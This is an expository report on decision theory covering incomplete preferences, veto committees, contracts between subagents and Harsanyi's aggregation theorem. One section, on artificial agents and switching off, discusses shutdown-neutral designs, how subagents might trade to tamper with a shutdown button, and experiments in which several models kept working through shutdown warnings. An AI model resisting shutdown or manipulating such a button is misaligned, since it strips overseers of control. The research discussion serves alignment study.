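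Judging welfare by unanimity can also rule out very few outcomes. Mandler shows that when people's preferences have such gaps, many or even all ways of dividing society's goods can be Pareto optimal, meaning that no change would be a Pareto improvement. If a factory then starts to harm its neighbors slightly, the division of goods may still count as optimal.

### Markets and hidden wealth

The veto model can also represent preferences that depend on history. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. He treats New York as two different states, one for each route. The traveler can never swap one for the other, so having no preference between them is harmless, and a veto committee can represent all of the traveler's preferences.

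In a market, the part of the history that matters is who owns what. Nate Soares gives an example in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. If p and m are the amounts that a trader owns, Alice's utility is 2 log p + log m and Bob's is log p + 2 log m, up to a choice of unit. Soares's two cases differ in the total amount of goods as well as in who owns them, so this report replaces his holdings with ones that always total 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms.

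| Distribution | Alice owns | Bob owns | Value of a mushroom to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 20 peppers, 50 mushrooms | 0.8 peppers |
| Second | 50 peppers, 20 mushrooms | 50 peppers, 80 mushrooms | 1.25 peppers |

In each row, Alice and Bob value a mushroom equally, so they have nothing to gain by trading with each other. Now suppose an outsider offers the market one pepper for one mushroom. Either trader would accept under the first distribution, but both would refuse under the second. No utility function that depends only on the market's total goods can fit both responses, because 101 peppers and 99 mushrooms would have to be better than 100 of each in the first case but no better in the second. Yet nobody can money-pump the market, because neither trader accepts a loss. Alice and Bob also won't move voluntarily from the first distribution to the second,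 since Alice would be much poorer. Their wealth can still shift when bets between them pay out, and this changes the market's later choices.

### When one consumer can stand for many

Economists have long asked when they can treat a population as a single "representative agent". In the 1950s W. M. Gorman worked out when total demand depends only on total income, not on how that income is distributed. *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018) explains that this requires everyone to spend an additional dollar in the same way. If Alice spends two-thirds of her wealth on peppers and Bob spends one-third, moving a dollar from Alice to Bob reduces the demand for peppers.

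A representative agent exists for Alice and Bob if their shares of total wealth never change. If each holds half, together they spend half their wealth on peppers at any price, like a single consumer with utility log p + log m. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, lists fixed shares among the special assumptions that make the method work, and says few economists would find these assumptions plausible.

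Even a representative whose choices match the group's can disagree with every member about which situation is better. Kirman describes a 1984 numerical example by Michael Jerison in which two consumers have fixed shares of income. The representative prefers the first of two situations, while both consumers prefer the second. A veto committee could never rank the two situations that way, because its preferences require every member's agreement.

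Jackson and Yariv's own theorem uses a stricter test, which requires the representative's utility function to belong to the same family as the members' and to equal a weighted average of their utilities. When people consume separately, only utility functions that are linear in consumption pass, meaning the hundredth pepper is worth as much as the first, so logarithmic functions fail. But a group that fails this test might still maximize a utility function of another form, so the theorem does not show that markets in general have no utility function.

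### Gains that a veto can block

The veto rule protects the committee from losses, but it can also prevent gains. Suppose Ruth and Sam hold tickets to Amsterdam. A travel agent offers to exchange them for tickets to Cardiff, and then to exchange those for tickets to Amsterdam with the $100 rebate. Both want the rebate, but Sam blocks the first exchange because it leads to Cardiff, and if he allowed it, Ruth would block the second. They keep their original tickets. Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who wrote *There are no coherence theorems*, raises this problem for Wentworth's rule. He attributes it to the rule judging each exchange without considering later ones, rather than to the gaps in the agent's preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems to support the view that agents with such gaps need not miss sure gains.

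Markets can miss gains too. In Soares's dialogue, one proposed trade takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms. Another gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. Together, the trades would have left Alice with two more peppers and Bob no worse off, and she could then have given him one of the peppers. Soares argues that sufficiently capable traders would find a way to make this deal. Wentworth calls the argument "something of an update", but points out that the pancreas and the thalamus will not start making side deals over the body's energy supply. Soares agrees that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. In *Why Not Subagents*, Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that members able to make contracts would capture such gains.

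## Whether bargaining members become one utility maximizer

A veto rule can make members miss large gains when they know that offers will come but not which ones. Suppose Alice and Bob will receive one of two equally likely offers. The first gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1. The second gives Bob $1,000,000 and costs Alice $1. Whoever would lose the dollar vetoes the deal, so they refuse whichever offer comes. If they agreed beforehand to accept it, each could expect to gain about $500,000. Soares used this example to argue that capable traders could take such gains even if they had no chance to trade with each other.

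*Why Not Subagents* develops the idea into a general argument that if the members of a veto committee can make contracts, the committee will end up with a single utility function. Wentworth had earlier claimed that such a committee did not need one, but now says Soares convinced him he was wrong.

### A contract about pizza

The committee in the example is the two authors, who have to share a pizza.

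| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David get a few chances to swap their pizza for another, chosen at random, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni better than mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Their vetoes block a route from mushroom to pepperoni that would leave both better off.

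They could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. The pair would then have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. But David might be worse off. Suppose they get one offer an evening for 80 evenings. On 20 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other 60 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. The table shows how many evenings they would eat each pizza and the utility each person would get, with expected values in the last row.

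| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60 | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Each gives up one veto | 0 | 20 | 60 | 180 | 200 |
| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 220 | 120 |

David would refuse the simple contract because he would lose too much anchovy. The proposed solution is to draw random numbers as soon as the contract is signed to decide who gives up a veto. With the right probabilities, the expected number of anchovy evenings stays at 60. The only change is that 20 evenings of mushroom become pepperoni, which both of them prefer.

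The contract has to be binding because John would sometimes like to back out. Two times in three, David keeps his veto and they eat anchovy on all 80 evenings. John then gets only 80, less than he would have had with no contract.

### From one contract to a utility function

In this argument, a group's preferences are strongly incomplete if there are three states such that the group prefers the second to the first but cannot rank the third against either. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are an example.

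1. The group starts with a veto rule, and the members consider only the current offer when they vote.
2. Before trading starts, they can make binding contracts, including randomized ones, at no cost.
3. They agree about how likely each offer is.
4. Whenever their preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract makes every member better off in expectation.
5. They keep signing such contracts until none are left.
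6. Preferences that are not strongly incomplete can be described by a utility function.

It follows that the group ends up with a utility function, unless the bargaining breaks down.

The fourth premise generalizes the pizza contract. If removing both vetoes gives the group less anchovy than before, David can keep his veto with some probability. If it gives the group more, John can keep his with some probability instead. The amount of anchovy changes continuously with these probabilities, so some probability restores the original amount.

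To see why the sixth premise holds, suppose David keeps his veto and John gives his up. Anchovy and pepperoni are then the only toppings the pair does not rank against each other. We can assign 0 to cheese, 1 to mushroom, 2 to both anchovy and pepperoni, and 3 to sausage, and the pair will accept exactly the swaps that raise this number. In general, we put states that the group does not rank against each other into the same set. Without strong incompleteness, the group must rank any two of these sets consistently, so we can number them from worst to best.

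This utility function ranks pizzas, which is less than the VNM theorem provides. An expected-utility maximizer must also rank lotteries in a way that satisfies independence, and the contracts do nothing to ensure that. A commenter raised this point, and Wentworth replied that he had not looked into violations of independence much. (If the group did satisfy all the VNM axioms, Harsanyi's theorem would make its utility a weighted sum of the members' utilities, given a mild further condition.)

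The argument also implies, oddly, that if a market has no utility function, its traders are missing out on gains, and someone could earn a fee by designing the contracts that capture them. The authors therefore ask economists who deny that markets have representative agents why they haven't gotten rich designing such contracts. But on Soares's view, if a market had every such contract, its utility function would depend on who owns what.

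### When the members might not sign

The authors point out that the members in their model are shortsighted when they trade but farsighted when they sign contracts. This makes sense if something else, such as a designer or evolution, sets the preferences in advance. Otherwise, the members should look ahead when they trade too. If many vegetarians were offering sausage pizza for mushroom, David and John would want a mushroom pizza to swap. Its value to them would fall as the time for trading ran out, or if they learned there were fewer vegetarians than they thought. A contract would then have to specify a policy for changing circumstances, because a fixed ranking would go out of date.

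The members may also disagree about which offers are coming. If David expects many more offers of pepperoni than John does, there may be no probabilities that both accept, but they could then bet on the offers.

Commenters on *Why Not Subagents* added that contracts cost money to write, and that even when contracts are free, rational traders with private information cannot always reach an efficient deal. The second point follows from the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. This problem is serious for markets, where traders rarely know what a deal is worth to the other side, but less serious for a designer who can set all the preferences at once.

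Another commenter objected that some moves are irreversible. Suppose David is dead and John is in prison. John can't be freed by a route that passes through a state in which he is dead and David is alive, because nobody can revive the dead. Wentworth accepts that the argument is weaker when a necessary trade has no chance of happening. The group would then be indifferent between keeping the gap in its preferences and filling it, because the new preference would never affect a choice.

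### Foresight instead of contracts

Elliott Thornley objects that the argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a veto rule that ignores future offers. He discusses two money pumps that work differently.

In the single-souring pump, the final offer is a slightly worse version of what the agent had at the start. Suppose Ruth and Sam hold tickets to Amsterdam with a $100 rebate. A travel agent offers to exchange them for tickets to Cardiff, and then to exchange those for tickets to Amsterdam without the rebate. The couple has no preference between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with or without the rebate. If they tossed a coin whenever they had no preference, they might accept both offers and lose $100. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposed preventing this with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Once the couple has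 given up Amsterdam with the rebate, the policy rules out Amsterdam without it, so they keep the tickets to Cardiff.

The single-sweetening pump instead offers trades that end in a slightly better version of what the agent started with. The couple's vetoes, for example, kept it from exchanging plain Amsterdam tickets for Cardiff tickets, and those for Amsterdam tickets with the rebate. Remembering past refusals does not help, because the couple has not yet refused anything better than what it has, so it needs to look ahead. Under Thornley's Caprice Rule, the agent compares whole sequences of trades, discards any that lead to something worse than another available sequence would, and chooses freely among the rest. Keeping the plain Amsterdam tickets is worse than making both exchanges, so the couple makes at least the first one and ends up with either Cardiff or Amsterdam with the rebate.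 In the same way, David and John would swap mushroom for anchovy if they knew they could then get pepperoni.

Gustafsson objects to such policies as he does to resoluteness: the rebate is gone by the second offer in the souring pump, so it should not affect the couple's choice. Thornley replies that an agent with gaps gives up very little by sticking to a plan. An agent with cyclic preferences can escape a money pump only by choosing something it likes less at some point, whereas the couple just uses its earlier choice to decide between two options it does not rank. Gustafsson and Thornley are partly arguing about different things, because Gustafsson's objection concerns whether the policy is rational, not whether it loses money.

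Wentworth's more practical objection is that an agent usually doesn't know which trades will come. In the sweetening pump, for example, there might be only a 50% chance that the travel agent makes the second offer. Thornley treats the first exchange as a lottery and argues that keeping the tickets is not a mistake if the couple has no preference between them and the lottery. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the exchange can't lead to anything the couple considers worse than Amsterdam and might lead to Amsterdam with the rebate.

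Sam's utilities show why the commenter's principle is too strong. He values Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 0, so an even chance of Cardiff is a large loss to him, and a possible $100 hardly makes up for it. The principle also leads to cycles. Suppose a coin toss gives the couple Cardiff with a $100 fee on heads and Amsterdam with a $100 rebate on tails. Plain Cardiff is better than the heads outcome and unranked against the tails outcome, so the principle makes Cardiff better than the toss. It likewise makes the toss better than plain Amsterdam, and therefore Cardiff better than Amsterdam. If we switch the cities, the same reasoning makes Amsterdam better than Cardiff.

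The pizza contract does not depend on this principle, since it raises both members' expected utility. It is less obviously an improvement for a single agent who has gaps in its preferences but no members. On some evenings the contract replaces mushroom with anchovy, and on others anchovy with pepperoni, and the agent has no preference about either change. The agent gains only if we compare the overall chances of each pizza. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that an agent should compare gambles this way. If they are right, an undivided agent has the same reason as David and John to want the contract.

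### What Petersen proved

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formalizes the case for foresight. It builds on work by the philosopher Richard Bradley, who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) that rational preferences can be incomplete and even intransitive, as long as they are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of preferences contains a strict one.

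Under Petersen's rule, dynamic strong maximality, the agent first rules out any available plan that is now worse than another. Among the remaining plans, it rules out any that was worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. It can then pick any plan that is left. The rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

Petersen proves that a Suzumura-consistent agent who follows this rule never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it can foresee. The result also covers uncertain outcomes. If the agent chooses its favorite plan anew at every step, the proof requires that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. The proof does not need this condition if the agent reasons backward from its last choice.

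An agent could still avoid losses by gradually coming to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it does not happen when the agent knows what choices it may face, and he compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but it did not prefer that option when it started. This is a conceptual argument, not a theorem, but Petersen does prove results for agents that encounter choices they had not anticipated. If no new outcomes become available, there is no trammelling. If some do, the agent may have to favor one unranked outcome over another, but its preferences always keep some gaps.

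Wentworth answers that the mule example supports his view, because the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favor that plan. He thinks all the trammelling happens at once, before the first step. Petersen replies that one choice reveals little about an agent's preferences. If offered Amsterdam, Amsterdam with a rebate, and Cardiff, the couple might choose Cardiff today and Amsterdam with the rebate tomorrow. This would not be indifference, because a rebate on Cardiff would not settle the choice.

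Petersen is right that incomplete preferences predict such an agent's choices better, but which predictions matter depends on why we care about the gaps in its preferences. To find out whether a trader can exploit the couple, we only need to know whether they ever choose a worse plan. If we want them to stay neutral between the two cities, we have to look at what they do after picking one.

### Whether the members would still gain

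Petersen's theorems show that incomplete preferences need not make an agent exploitable. Its members might still gain from a contract, though, and the pizza example shows that this depends on which plans are available. Here are the four plans for the same 80 evenings that involve no random draw.

| Plan | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both kinds of swap | 200 | 100 |
| Accept only mushroom → anchovy | 240 | 80 |
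| Accept only anchovy → pepperoni | 140 | 220 |
| Accept both | 180 | 200 |

None of these plans is better for both members than any other, so Petersen's rule allows the pair to refuse every swap. If they can draw lots, the rule no longer allows this, because the randomized contract would give David 220 and John 120, which is better for both than refusing. No contract could then make both members better off than the plan they choose, and in that sense foresight achieves the same result as a contract.

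The rule alone doesn't determine which plan the members would agree to. It would also let the pair accept only the swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, which leaves David with 140 instead of the 200 he would get by using his veto. A single agent might have no objection to this plan, but David would never agree to it. Members who bargain will accept only plans that leave each of them at least as well off as no agreement, and they still have to choose among those plans.

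### Artificial agents that accept being switched off

The dispute became more urgent when Thornley entered an AI alignment contest with a proposal that relies on incomplete preferences. He wanted to design an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the theorem behind the proposal. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent does nothing and 10% if it interferes. An agent that prefers what it expects to happen without a press will interfere, because that raises the chance of no press from 50% to 90%. An agent that prefers what it expects to happen after a press will try to get the button pressed. The theorem assumes, among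 other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it reasons backward from later choices, and that it does not care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

An agent with complete preferences could stay neutral about shutdown only by being indifferent between shutting down and every available way of carrying on. It would then also be indifferent among all the ways of carrying on, which would make it useless. Thornley's solution is to make the agent's preferences incomplete. The agent ranks any two trajectories, or complete courses of events, in which it shuts down at the same time, but not trajectories of different lengths. It might prefer earning $20 in ten hours to earning $10 in ten hours, but have no preference between either of these and earning $5 in five hours. Slightly improving one of two unranked trajectories does not make the agent prefer it, so the agent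 would have no reason to give up anything for a longer or shorter run.

Wentworth suggests thinking of this agent as a committee with one member for each possible shutdown time, each caring only about what happens if shutdown comes at that time. He worries that the members would trade. Suppose one member cares only about what happens if the button is pressed, and another only about what happens if it is not. Suppose also that two situations are equally likely. In the first, a press is worth 10 to the first member and no press is worth 2 to the second. In the second, a press is worth 2 to the first member and no press is worth 10 to the second. If the button has a 50% chance of being pressed in both situations, each member expects 3. If the agent makes sure that the button is pressed in the first situation and not in the second, each expects 5, so both members gain from tampering that the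 design was meant to prevent.

Petersen responds that Thornley's proposal adds other requirements, including, roughly, that the agent must not mind shifting probability between shutdown times. But Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it met these requirements and also followed his own rule, so his theorems do not settle whether the members would trade. Thornley also acknowledges that an agent with a gap between two trajectories lacks the usual reason to keep that gap. Agents generally want to keep their preferences because changing them would lead to choices they now dislike, but this agent would not object to choosing either trajectory. Thornley considered training agents to value their current pattern of preferences, but said he would not want to rely on that.

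Later work has considered relaxing other VNM axioms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that no robot can be both useful and willing to shut down if its utility is the sum of a fixed value for shutdown and a value for its task. The value of shutting down has to depend on what the human asks for. The paper also proposes lexicographic utilities, where the robot compares two options by the more important consideration first and uses the next only to break ties. No amount of success at the task could then make up for ignoring an instruction. This gives up the continuity axiom, since no mixture of outcomes can balance the two considerations.

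Thorstad also emphasizes that preferences can depend on a request. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when asked. He doubts that the case for catastrophic resistance to shutdown is as strong as its proponents think. In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen leading models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) kept working through a shutdown warning in 88% to 95% of trials. When told to allow the shutdown, o3 kept working in 2% of trials, GPT-5 in 0% and Grok 4 in 72%. The strongest wording of the instruction reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. None of the models tested had Thornley's gaps, so the experiments are evidence about how much his proposal is needed, but not about whether it works. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions to the shutdown problem, including Thornley's, greatly reduce a model's performance, and that developers need better evidence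 of resistance before they can tell whether the loss in performance is justified.

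## Harsanyi's theorem and adding up utilities

David and John's contracts settled how they would rank pizzas, but not gambles. If a group ranks gambles as an expected-utility maximizer does, and also respects its members' unanimous views, its ranking must follow a weighted sum of their utilities. The economist John Harsanyi used this result in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) to defend utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being.

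### What the theorem says

The theorem has three conditions:

- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the VNM axioms.
- The group's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This condition is called Pareto indifference.

Let u₁, …, uₙ be utility functions for the members and U a utility function for the group. Then there are fixed numbers w₀, w₁, …, wₙ such that, for every outcome x,

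U(x) = w₀ + w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

The constant w₀ never affects a choice. The other numbers are the members' weights, and so far they can be zero or negative. Suppose Ruth and Sam, as a couple, rank Amsterdam and Cardiff equal first and Bangkok last. Giving each partner a weight of −1 produces this ranking, since Amsterdam and Cardiff then score −1 and Bangkok scores −1.15. But the couple then prefers a gamble that both partners like less than Bangkok, with a 70% chance of Cardiff and a 30% chance of Amsterdam.

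The strong Pareto condition rules this out. It requires the group to find A at least as good as B whenever every member does, and to strictly prefer A if at least one member also strictly prefers it. If this condition replaces Pareto indifference, the weights can all be chosen to be positive.

The theorem assumes that the group maximizes expected utility and shows what form its utility function must then take. It therefore gives no reason to think that a composite agent must satisfy the VNM axioms.

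### A proof for two members

1. Plot every lottery as a point, with Ruth's expected utility r on the horizontal axis and Sam's expected utility s on the vertical one. Amsterdam is at (0, 1), Bangkok at (0.75, 0.4) and Cardiff at (1, 0).
2. If two lotteries share a point, both partners are indifferent between them. By Pareto indifference the couple is too, so its utility depends only on the point.
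3. A coin toss between two lotteries lies halfway between their points. Since the couple maximizes expected utility, its utility for the toss is also halfway between its utilities for the two lotteries. The same holds for other odds, so the couple's utility changes at a steady rate along any straight line.
4. A function with this property must have the form w₀ + w₁r + w₂s, which is the weighted sum.
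5. Some lotteries differ only in how good they are for Ruth. Under strong Pareto the couple prefers the one that is better for her, so w₁ is positive. The same reasoning applies to Sam and w₂.

With only these three cities, some set of weights fits any VNM ranking the couple could have. Suppose we add a fourth city, Edinburgh, worth 0.25 to Ruth and 0.6 to Sam. A coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff is worth 0.5 to each of them, and so is a coin toss between Bangkok and Edinburgh. By Pareto indifference, the couple must be indifferent between the two tosses, so its utilities for the other three cities determine its utility for Edinburgh. If it values Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 1.9 and Cardiff at 2, then Edinburgh has to be worth 1 + 2 − 1.9 = 1.1. A weight of 2 on Ruth and 1 on Sam gives all four numbers. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) use pairs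 of lotteries like these to prove the theorem for any number of members. They note that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which led later writers to supply various new proofs.

Real groups will rarely meet the conditions exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a group is nearly indifferent whenever all its members are indifferent, its utility is still close to a weighted sum.

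A version of the theorem also covers preferences with gaps, where each member has a set of utility functions and so does the group. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) cites a 2015 result by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in which every function in the group's set is a weighted sum of one function from each member's set. Ruth and Sam's veto committee fits this pattern, because one of its two functions puts all the weight on Ruth and the other puts it all on Sam. The 2026 paper adds a second unanimity condition, which prevents the group from ignoring any combination of its members' functions.

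### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi had a separate argument for adding utilities, based on a choice behind a veil of ignorance. Greaves sets out both arguments in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. An observer must choose a city for the couple, knowing that she will then become Ruth or Sam with equal probability, so her gambles are over positions such as being Sam in Cardiff. She satisfies the VNM axioms, and when she is certain to be Ruth, she ranks lotteries as Ruth does. She therefore ranks cities by the sum of Ruth's and Sam's utilities. Her own preferences between positions, such as being Ruth in Cardiff and being Sam in Amsterdam, determine the units of those utilities.

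John Rawls, whose theory of justice also uses a veil of ignorance, argued that people behind it would instead make the worst-off person as well off as possible. That dispute does not affect the 1955 theorem, which does not assume an observer who can imagine being each member. This theorem is more useful for composite agents because the group's preferences could come from a contract, a designer or a habit.

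### Where the weights come from

The theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. Because each member's unit of utility is arbitrary, Greaves can choose units that make every weight 1 and write the conclusion as an unweighted sum. But she concedes that the theorem supports only weighted utilitarianism, in which some people may count for more than others.

Harsanyi (2008), *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, treats the comparisons needed to set the weights as an ordinary part of life. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert considers which friend would enjoy it most. Utilitarians need to compare only gains and losses, since changing the zero point of anyone's utility would not change which option has the largest sum. Harsanyi thinks that people's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience, and that the same psychological laws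 connect these causes to utility in everyone. We know little about those laws, so our comparisons may be wrong, but he denies that this makes the comparisons meaningless. He is less confident about hard cases, such as how much other people enjoy a kind of abstract art that he does not enjoy himself.

According to an online comment by Nebel, the philosopher John Broome thinks that we compare two people's benefits by judging which counts for more. The weights would then be the comparison, so nobody could check them against an earlier measurement. Members who bargain over a merger may not compare benefits at all. Their weights could reflect who has more power to refuse, and the theorem would still hold.

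### Whether the sum measures welfare

The economist Amartya Sen objected that even with the right weights, the sum would not measure total welfare. Weymark formalized this objection and later summarized it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) as the claim that VNM theory provides only an ordering, while utilitarianism needs amounts of welfare.

Ruth would give up Bangkok for a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam only if the chance of Cardiff were at least 75%. Perhaps her well-being in Bangkok would be halfway between her well-being in the other two cities, and she demands 75% because she dislikes risk. If Sam's utilities do match his welfare, and the couple's units are comparable, Bangkok produces 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 units of welfare, less than the 1 unit from either other city. The sum of their VNM utilities still ranks Bangkok first.

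Harsanyi replied that Sen would have us choose policies by a sum of VNM utilities while refusing to call ourselves utilitarians, which he called a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks this misses Sen's point but defends Harsanyi on other grounds. She compares "twice as much well-being" to "a cube twice as big", which could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume. She argues that before decision theory, the way people used the word "well-being" didn't settle which scale it referred to, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise with VNM utilities. Her argument is weaker if people can tell by introspection that one improvement is twice as large as another, as Sen believed. Sen's objection concerns what the sum means, so it matters much more for deciding whether a group ought to maximize the sum than for predicting what the group will do.

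### Scaling every member from zero to one

Relative utilitarianism sets the weights by rescaling each member's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, and then adds up the results. Ruth's and Sam's utilities are already on this scale, so the rule chooses Bangkok, with a sum of 1.15.

Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of the rule. They distinguish the menu, which contains the options available now, from the larger set of all possible options, and they start from five conditions:

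- Rationality: on every menu, the group's ranking satisfies the VNM axioms.
- Strong Pareto, as above.
- Anonymity: exchanging two members' preferences does not change the group's ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: members' preferences about options off the menu do not affect the ranking.
- Menu independence: removing some options does not change the ranking of the others.

No rule satisfies all five conditions, a result related to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The paper avoids this impossibility by weakening one of the last two conditions so that it applies only to "comparable" options. An option is comparable to a set of others if each member of the group is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set, so no member ranks it above or below every option in the set.

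In the first theorem, menu independence applies only to the removal of comparable options, and the other four conditions are unchanged. A rule meets these conditions if and only if it adds up utilities scaled from 0 to 1 on the current menu. In the second, menu independence holds in full, but the group has to ignore off-menu preferences only if they are about comparable options. The rule must then scale utilities over all possible options. Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n members, or eight for a couple.

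The drawback of the first rule is that an option nobody wants can change the choice. Suppose the couple adds Dublin to its options. Ruth hates the idea so much that Dublin would be worth −1 on her old scale, while Sam gives it 0.2.

| City | Ruth, before | Sam | Sum, before | Ruth, after | Sum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.15 | 0.875 | 1.275 |
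| Cardiff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dublin | – | 0.2 | – | 0 | 0.2 |

Adding Dublin stretches Ruth's scale, so the differences between the other cities shrink on that scale and Sam gets Amsterdam. He would therefore have a reason to suggest places she can't stand.

The rule also exposes the household to the money pump again. When only two mugs are on offer, each housemate gives 1 to the preferred mug and 0 to the other, so adding up the scores is the same as majority voting. The household satisfies the VNM axioms on every menu, but if it treats each offer as a separate menu, it will still pay for a series of trades that ends with the mug it started with.

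The second rule avoids this by using one scale for every decision, but its choices then depend on options that nobody can choose. Sometimes that dependence seems right. In an example by Pearce, four children would each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 if a fifth child dies of a curable illness. A planner who looks only at these two options sees four preferences against one. Once the planner also considers possibilities in which each of the four would die, one extra toy looks trivial. But someone has to decide what counts as possible, and under this rule, merely treating Dublin as possible would send the couple to Amsterdam. Peitler and Schlag admit that a planner who could pick the context freely could justify almost anything. They recommend the first rule for bargaining and the second for public policy.

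Peitler and Schlag also apply the first rule to the successive selves of one person. Suppose Ruth can divide a box of chocolates between Monday and Tuesday, and her enjoyment is proportional to the amount she eats. Monday's Ruth counts Tuesday's chocolate at half its value, and Tuesday's Ruth doesn't care what she ate on Monday. Each self would most like to eat the whole box on her own day, so both are already on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum gives Monday's chocolate a weight of 1 and Tuesday's a weight of 1.5, so Ruth should save it all for Tuesday. Treating the selves equally thus favors the later one, because Monday's Ruth enjoys looking forward to Tuesday's chocolate but Tuesday's Ruth gets nothing from looking back. The result depends on Tuesday's Ruth not caring about Monday's chocolate, and Peitler and Schlag leave open whether that is plausible.

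### Dividing a cake

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who models agents as coalitions of subagents, thinks that Harsanyi's theorem leaves too few ways to merge agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a utility equal to the amount of cake they get, and they want to create one agent to divide ten cakes between them. Under the theorem, the new agent maximizes w₁a + w₂b, where a and b are Alice's and Bob's shares and w₁ and w₂ are their weights. If Alice's weight is 1.01 and Bob's is 1, she gets all ten cakes. If the weights are equal, every division scores the same, and a tiny outside incentive could shift all the cakes to one of them. The agent cannot value an even split for its own sake. Tossing a coin to decide whether the agent serves only Alice or only Bob would be fair, but an expected-utility maximizer can't prefer the toss to both of its results, and the loser would want to break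 the deal.

One commenter replied that people with such utilities would be happy to gamble. Alice values a one-half chance of ten cakes exactly as much as five cakes for certain, and she would prefer the gamble if it gave her more cake on average. For example, suppose that their ingredients would make twelve cakes for one person or eight for the other, and that neither yet knows which person they are. Splitting the ingredients equally gives one person six cakes and the other four, an average of five. An agent that weights their utilities equally would make all twelve cakes for the first person, so each of them can expect six on average.

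The extreme result also depends on the linear utilities. If Alice and Bob each had utility equal to the square root of the number of cakes they received, equal weights would give them five each, and doubling Alice's weight would give her eight and Bob two. Most people value their tenth cake less than their first, so the linear example is a poor guide to ordinary mergers.

### Every efficient merger is a weighted sum

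Another commenter defended weighted sums without assuming that the group satisfies the VNM axioms. Two agents who merge should at least reach the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither can gain unless the other loses. Otherwise another merger would be better for both. If they can use lotteries, every point on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities.

Ruth and Sam's frontier consists of two straight lines, from Amsterdam to Bangkok and from Bangkok to Cardiff. With Sam's weight fixed at 1, the weighted sum is highest for Amsterdam if Ruth's weight is below 0.8, for Bangkok if it is between 0.8 and 1.6, and for Cardiff if it is above 1.6. At exactly 0.8, Amsterdam, Bangkok and every lottery between them tie, so if the couple wanted an even chance of those two cities, they would need this weight and a coin toss to break the tie. Where a frontier curves, as it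 does with the square-root cakes, each point has its own weights and no toss is needed. The commenter expects most realistic frontiers to be curved.

The argument also explains why the weights should stay the same from one decision to the next. Suppose that in one decision a group takes 1.5 units from Bob to give Alice 1, and in another it takes 1.5 from Alice to give Bob 1. Both would be half a unit better off if the group did neither.

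This is a stronger case for a single maximizer than Harsanyi's theorem, because it starts from what the members want. But it concerns one complete plan, which the members choose in advance and then carry out, and it assumes they agree on the probabilities. It also doesn't determine which point on the frontier to aim for.

### Lies and broken promises

Ngo answers that members often have no safe way to reach the frontier. In his example of a marriage, Ruth makes some of the couple's decisions and Sam makes others, so their choices will sometimes clash when they can't consult each other. They could avoid this waste by letting Ruth decide everything, provided she counts Sam's utility as well as her own. But once she has that power, she has no reason to keep counting it. Sam might sensibly prefer to keep some control and accept the waste, as countries accept the inefficiency of democracy.

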